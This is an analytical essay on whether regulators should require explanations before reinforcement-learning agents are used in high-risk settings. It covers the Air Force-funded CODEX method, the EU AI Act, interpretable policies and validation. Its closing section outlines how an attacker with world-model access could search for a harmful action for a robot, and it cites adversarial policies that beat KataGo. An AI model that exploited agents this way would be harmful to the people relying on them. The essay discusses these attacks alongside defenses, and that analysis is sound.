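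## Whether explanation should be required before high-risk use

The case for CODEX rests on the claim that reinforcement learning has seen little adoption in high-risk settings because it is hard to explain agents' actions and build users' trust. Mathes and colleagues open their abstract with this claim, but they don't measure adoption or trust, and they cite no survey of organisations that considered using an agent and decided against it.

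### Why the Air Force paid for CODEX

The US Air Force had made much the same claim in April 2021, when it asked small companies for proposals. In the call, reproduced in HigherGov's *Explainable Decision-Making Pitch Day for Trusted AI*, it described explanation as a way to build trust and as important for the wider use of such agents, particularly in safety-critical and defence systems. It also named the two difficulties that Mathes and colleagues give as their motivation, changing observations and long-term objectives. Their account of what holds agents back therefore closely follows their sponsor's and adds little independent evidence.

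Assured Information Security won the $999,844 contract in January 2022, in a competition that drew 21 offers according to Federal Compass' *Counterfactual Demonstrations for Explanation (CODEX)*. The Air Force later extended the contract from June to October 2023. In the award abstract, which Inknowvation reproduces, the company proposed to make reinforcement learning practical for widespread military and commercial use. It wanted to build trust in an agent as a whole rather than explain single decisions.

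The call was for late-stage development. The Air Force wanted a working prototype, a plan for getting it to users and details of how it would fit with other systems. The paper evaluates the method on two games and has no user study, which is well short of that, though it may not cover everything the team did under the contract.

The Air Force also considered it essential that explanations include a measure of their uncertainty, which the lines in CODEX's summaries don't. "The door is open" looks the same whether the decoder drew the door clearly or the tagging program only just recognised it. The silhouette and cosine scores measure how tidy the clusters are, not how likely a line is to be true.

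Other awards suggest real demand for explanations. The same Air Force laboratory gave Charles River Analytics $1.8 million to explain deep reinforcement-learning agents, according to the company's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*. In a later call, summarised in Sweetspot's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL) for Command and Control (C2)*, the Department of Defense sought explanations for agents that help direct military operations. At least one large potential user is willing to pay for explanations, but we don't know whether it would deploy the agents once it had them.

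### What else holds agents back

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles, one of which is that operators want explainable policies. Others include learning from few samples, obeying safety constraints, coping with delays and writing down a reward that captures what people want. An agent that must crash many times to learn to fly is unusable on a real aircraft, even if its policy can be explained well.

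The Air Force's own example supports the same conclusion. Its call mentions self-driving cars, where high-performing systems still cause fatal accidents that are hard to explain. Companies evidently put these cars on the road without solving the problem of explanation, and the accidents seem at least as good a reason for distrust as the difficulty of explaining them.

People also use systems they can't explain when the systems are useful enough. DeepSeek's R1, a language model released in January 2025, learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and it spread quickly although nobody could fully explain how it reached its answers. A chatbot is very different from a controller that lands an aircraft, so its adoption is weak evidence about high-risk settings.

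Researchers could test the claim about adoption directly by offering the same agent to two groups of operators, one with explanations and one without, and recording how many in each group were still using it a year later. Higher use in the group with explanations would support the claim, but it would not show that the extra use was good, since explanations can also make people rely on a bad agent.

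### Reasons to require an explanation

The argument from adoption is weak, but there are better arguments for requiring explanations, and they don't depend on whether explanations make agents popular.

One argument for requiring an explanation is that a high reward can hide an error. In Door Key, an agent that has memorised a route earns full reward until somebody moves the key. An explanation that revealed the memorised route would let an engineer fix the agent before then, but CODEX's summary of a successful episode would not reveal it.

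Operators also need to know when to step in. An explanation must arrive before any harm occurs to help with this, but CODEX summarises an episode after it has ended. MiniLM is fast enough for a program to rerun the summary every few steps, but a new state would still have to last about ten steps before its tags could form their own cluster. A simple alarm for unfamiliar states would probably help operators more.

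After an accident, a record of what an agent's world model predicted could help investigators find the cause. Suppose a delivery drone flies into a power line. If its world model predicted a clear path, the training data or the sensors may be at fault. If the model predicted the collision and the policy still kept the drone on course, the problem is more likely to be the reward or the policy's training. The policy doesn't use those predictions when it chooses actions, however. Investigators can also settle much of the question of responsibility without such a record, because a company that sends out an untested drone is at fault whatever the drone's network contains.

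The remaining reason is that the law may require it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

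| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear instructions | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I |
| Article 14 | Providers must design a system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The same dates |
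| Article 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it seriously affects | 2 August 2026 |

None of these articles requires an explanation of every action. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques as one way for providers to meet parts of the article. A provider could attach CODEX summaries to the instructions, but would still have to explain what the agent can't do and when its output is unreliable.

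The Omnibus postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the date of 2 August 2026 given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still seems to stand. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people may have a right they can't enforce until then. The Act covers systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use.

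The right to an explanation under Article 86 also has a large gap for reinforcement learning. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded*, notes that the right excludes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These are some of the most likely places to use an agent that controls something over many steps. If an agent running the traffic lights delayed an ambulance, the patient couldn't use Article 86 to ask why, though Articles 13 and 14 would still protect the operator's ability to understand and override the agent.

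The AI Act does not cover exclusively military systems, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Its duties would not apply to an agent that the Air Force explained with CODEX, though all of them might apply to a commercial version sold in Europe.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely confirmed that people already have a similar right under data-protection law. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, written shortly before the EU adopted the Act, had questioned how much Article 86 would add if they did. In the court case, a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed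 the result might be. Such an explanation is a counterfactual, but it changes the facts about the person rather than the action, so it is closer to removing a ghost from a Pacman image than to anything CODEX does.

### Aircraft and robots

Aviation has its own safety law, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to it directly. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus sets no deadline for those rules.

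The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operation from those that engineers and investigators need before or after a flight. The distinction is useful because a pilot may have two seconds to decide whether to take over, while an investigator can spend a month on a single flight. An episode summary clearly suits the investigator, who would also have the full record to check it against.

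The Omnibus treats machinery, which includes many robots, more strictly than aviation. The Commission must add to the machinery rules requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Using a policy that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) objects to relying on explanations of opaque models. An explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin also argues that interpretable models often perform just as well, especially on data with meaningful columns. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS,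 a proprietary tool used in American courts.

The Door Key task supports her view. Given the positions of the objects, a few rules are enough to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal, so the task requires neither a 2,048-number latent state nor a method for explaining one. The antenna task in Terra and colleagues' study also supports her view to some extent. Two-level rules earned 98 per cent of the original agent's reward there, so an operator could reasonably use the rules instead of the network.

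The usual reply is that readable policies don't work for hard tasks. If the agent sees a game as pixels, a decision tree would have to split on the brightness of individual pixels, and nobody could read it. One compromise is to train an opaque network to find the objects and use readable rules to choose the action. The network might still mistake a shadow for a key, but an engineer could tell whether a bad action came from the network misidentifying an object or from a bad rule.

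Researchers have tried many readable policies, but not all of this work focuses on interpretability. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly. Of these, 20 use a hierarchy in which one policy chooses among simpler ones, but only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability, while the others mainly aim at performance. Another 12 works use rules, 10 use decision trees, and the rest use graphs, equations or programs.

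Rudin and colleagues have since strengthened the argument. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that noisy tabular data often allows many different models with about the same accuracy, so a simple one is likely to be among them. It is much less clear whether this extends to policies that act over hundreds of steps, because small differences between two policies can lead to quite different states.

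Before asking a regulator to accept an opaque agent accompanied by an explanation, a developer should probably have to train a readable policy for the same task and report how much worse it performs. If the difference is small, there is little reason to use the opaque agent in a high-risk setting.

### Testing instead of explaining

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) doubts that explanation is necessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because patients got better. Theories about mechanisms have also often been wrong. London would rather regulators restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

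Delaying the use of a system can also cause harm. Suppose trials suggest that a controller for hospital ventilators would prevent 20 deaths a year. If the trials are right, withholding it for two years while researchers work on an explanation would result in 40 preventable deaths. The explanation would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify the delay.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that explanations can themselves do harm. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they discuss heat maps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that influenced a model's diagnosis. A bright patch shows which area mattered but not which feature within it, and doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanation methods can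 help developers and auditors examine a model's overall behaviour.

CODEX's lines about marines moving closer to shards invite the same kind of mistake, because readers may take the movement for a goal.

These are strong objections to relying on explanations, but validation is harder for an agent than for a drug or a diagnosis. An agent's actions affect which situations it faces next, so records of how doctors treated patients are weak evidence of what would happen under a policy that treats them differently. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulation, two standard evaluation methods ranked the worse policy higher. A trial in which the agent treats patients avoids this problem but exposes them to the agent's mistakes.

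Excellent average performance can also hide a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it was otherwise a poor player, and a human expert could copy its strategy. Millions of ordinary games had not exposed the fault. An adversarial test found it, rather than an explanation, so the example supports better testing at least as much as it supports requiring explanations.

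Averages are also of limited use to somebody who has received a bad decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance or jobs if they don't know how a company reached them. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time gives one person in 20 a wrong answer, and that person can't tell from the validation results that hers is wrong. This is the best argument for a right to explanation, but it applies to decisions about individuals and has much less force for an agent that adjusts antennas.

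### What a summary could add to an approval decision

Suppose a regulator receives CODEX summaries of 100 episodes along with an application to use an agent. The most obvious problem is that a rare failure may not be in any of them. If failures are independent, the chance that 100 episodes contain none is:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Below 0.01% |
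| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high for an agent that runs thousands of times a day, and 100 summaries that show no failures are almost no evidence that the rate is lower. Generating more summaries wouldn't help much, because somebody has to read them. A simulator can run a million episodes and count the failures automatically.

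Summaries could be useful after that count. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million episodes would contain about 100 failures, and a regulator would want to know whether they had anything in common. Comparing summaries of those 100 episodes with summaries of 100 successes might show that the agent usually failed after dropping the key. This only works if dropping the key still appears in the summaries after clustering, so the regulator should also ask for the points that the clustering left out as noise.

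The regulator should choose the episodes and fix the settings in advance. A developer who picked both could leave out an unfavourable pattern without stating anything false, much as the first summary of episode 4 omitted the marines' groups. The developer would also have to submit new summaries after retraining the agent, because the old ones would describe the previous policy.

On present evidence, a regulator shouldn't require a summary like CODEX's, or accept one in place of tests. Developers could easily satisfy a general requirement for "an explanation" with text that reads well and reveals little. It would be better to require evidence for a particular purpose, such as proof that operators notice when the agent is about to fail, and let developers use explanations where these help provide that evidence.

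### When an explanation helps an attacker

Explanations can also be misused. In their ethical statement, Mathes and colleagues warn about the robot on the stairs and note that the consequences could be severe if the robot worked in healthcare or handled dangerous materials. They call for more discussion of how to prevent this but propose no safeguard.

Stairs are easy to guess, so this attacker learns little. The danger is greater when the failure isn't obvious. Someone with access to the world model could try thousands of alternative actions, rank them by predicted reward and pick the worst. This search could find a harmless-looking turn that leaves the robot stuck in a doorway, which no outsider would have thought of.

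The attacker also needs a way to make the robot take the action. In the example, the robot has to accept an order to use the stairs even though its own model predicts a fall. A sensibly designed robot would refuse that order, or at least ask a second person to confirm it, so the prediction that helps the attacker can also protect the robot. Engineers could also run the same search before deployment and fix or block the worst actions they find.

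Keeping explanations secret would offer only partial protection. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent against its network, without an explanation of its play. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest operators to learn the agent's limits, although Article 13 is supposed to ensure that they can. A reasonable compromise is to give operators the counterfactuals relevant to their work, limit unrestricted searches to the engineers and auditors who need them, and log who runs them.
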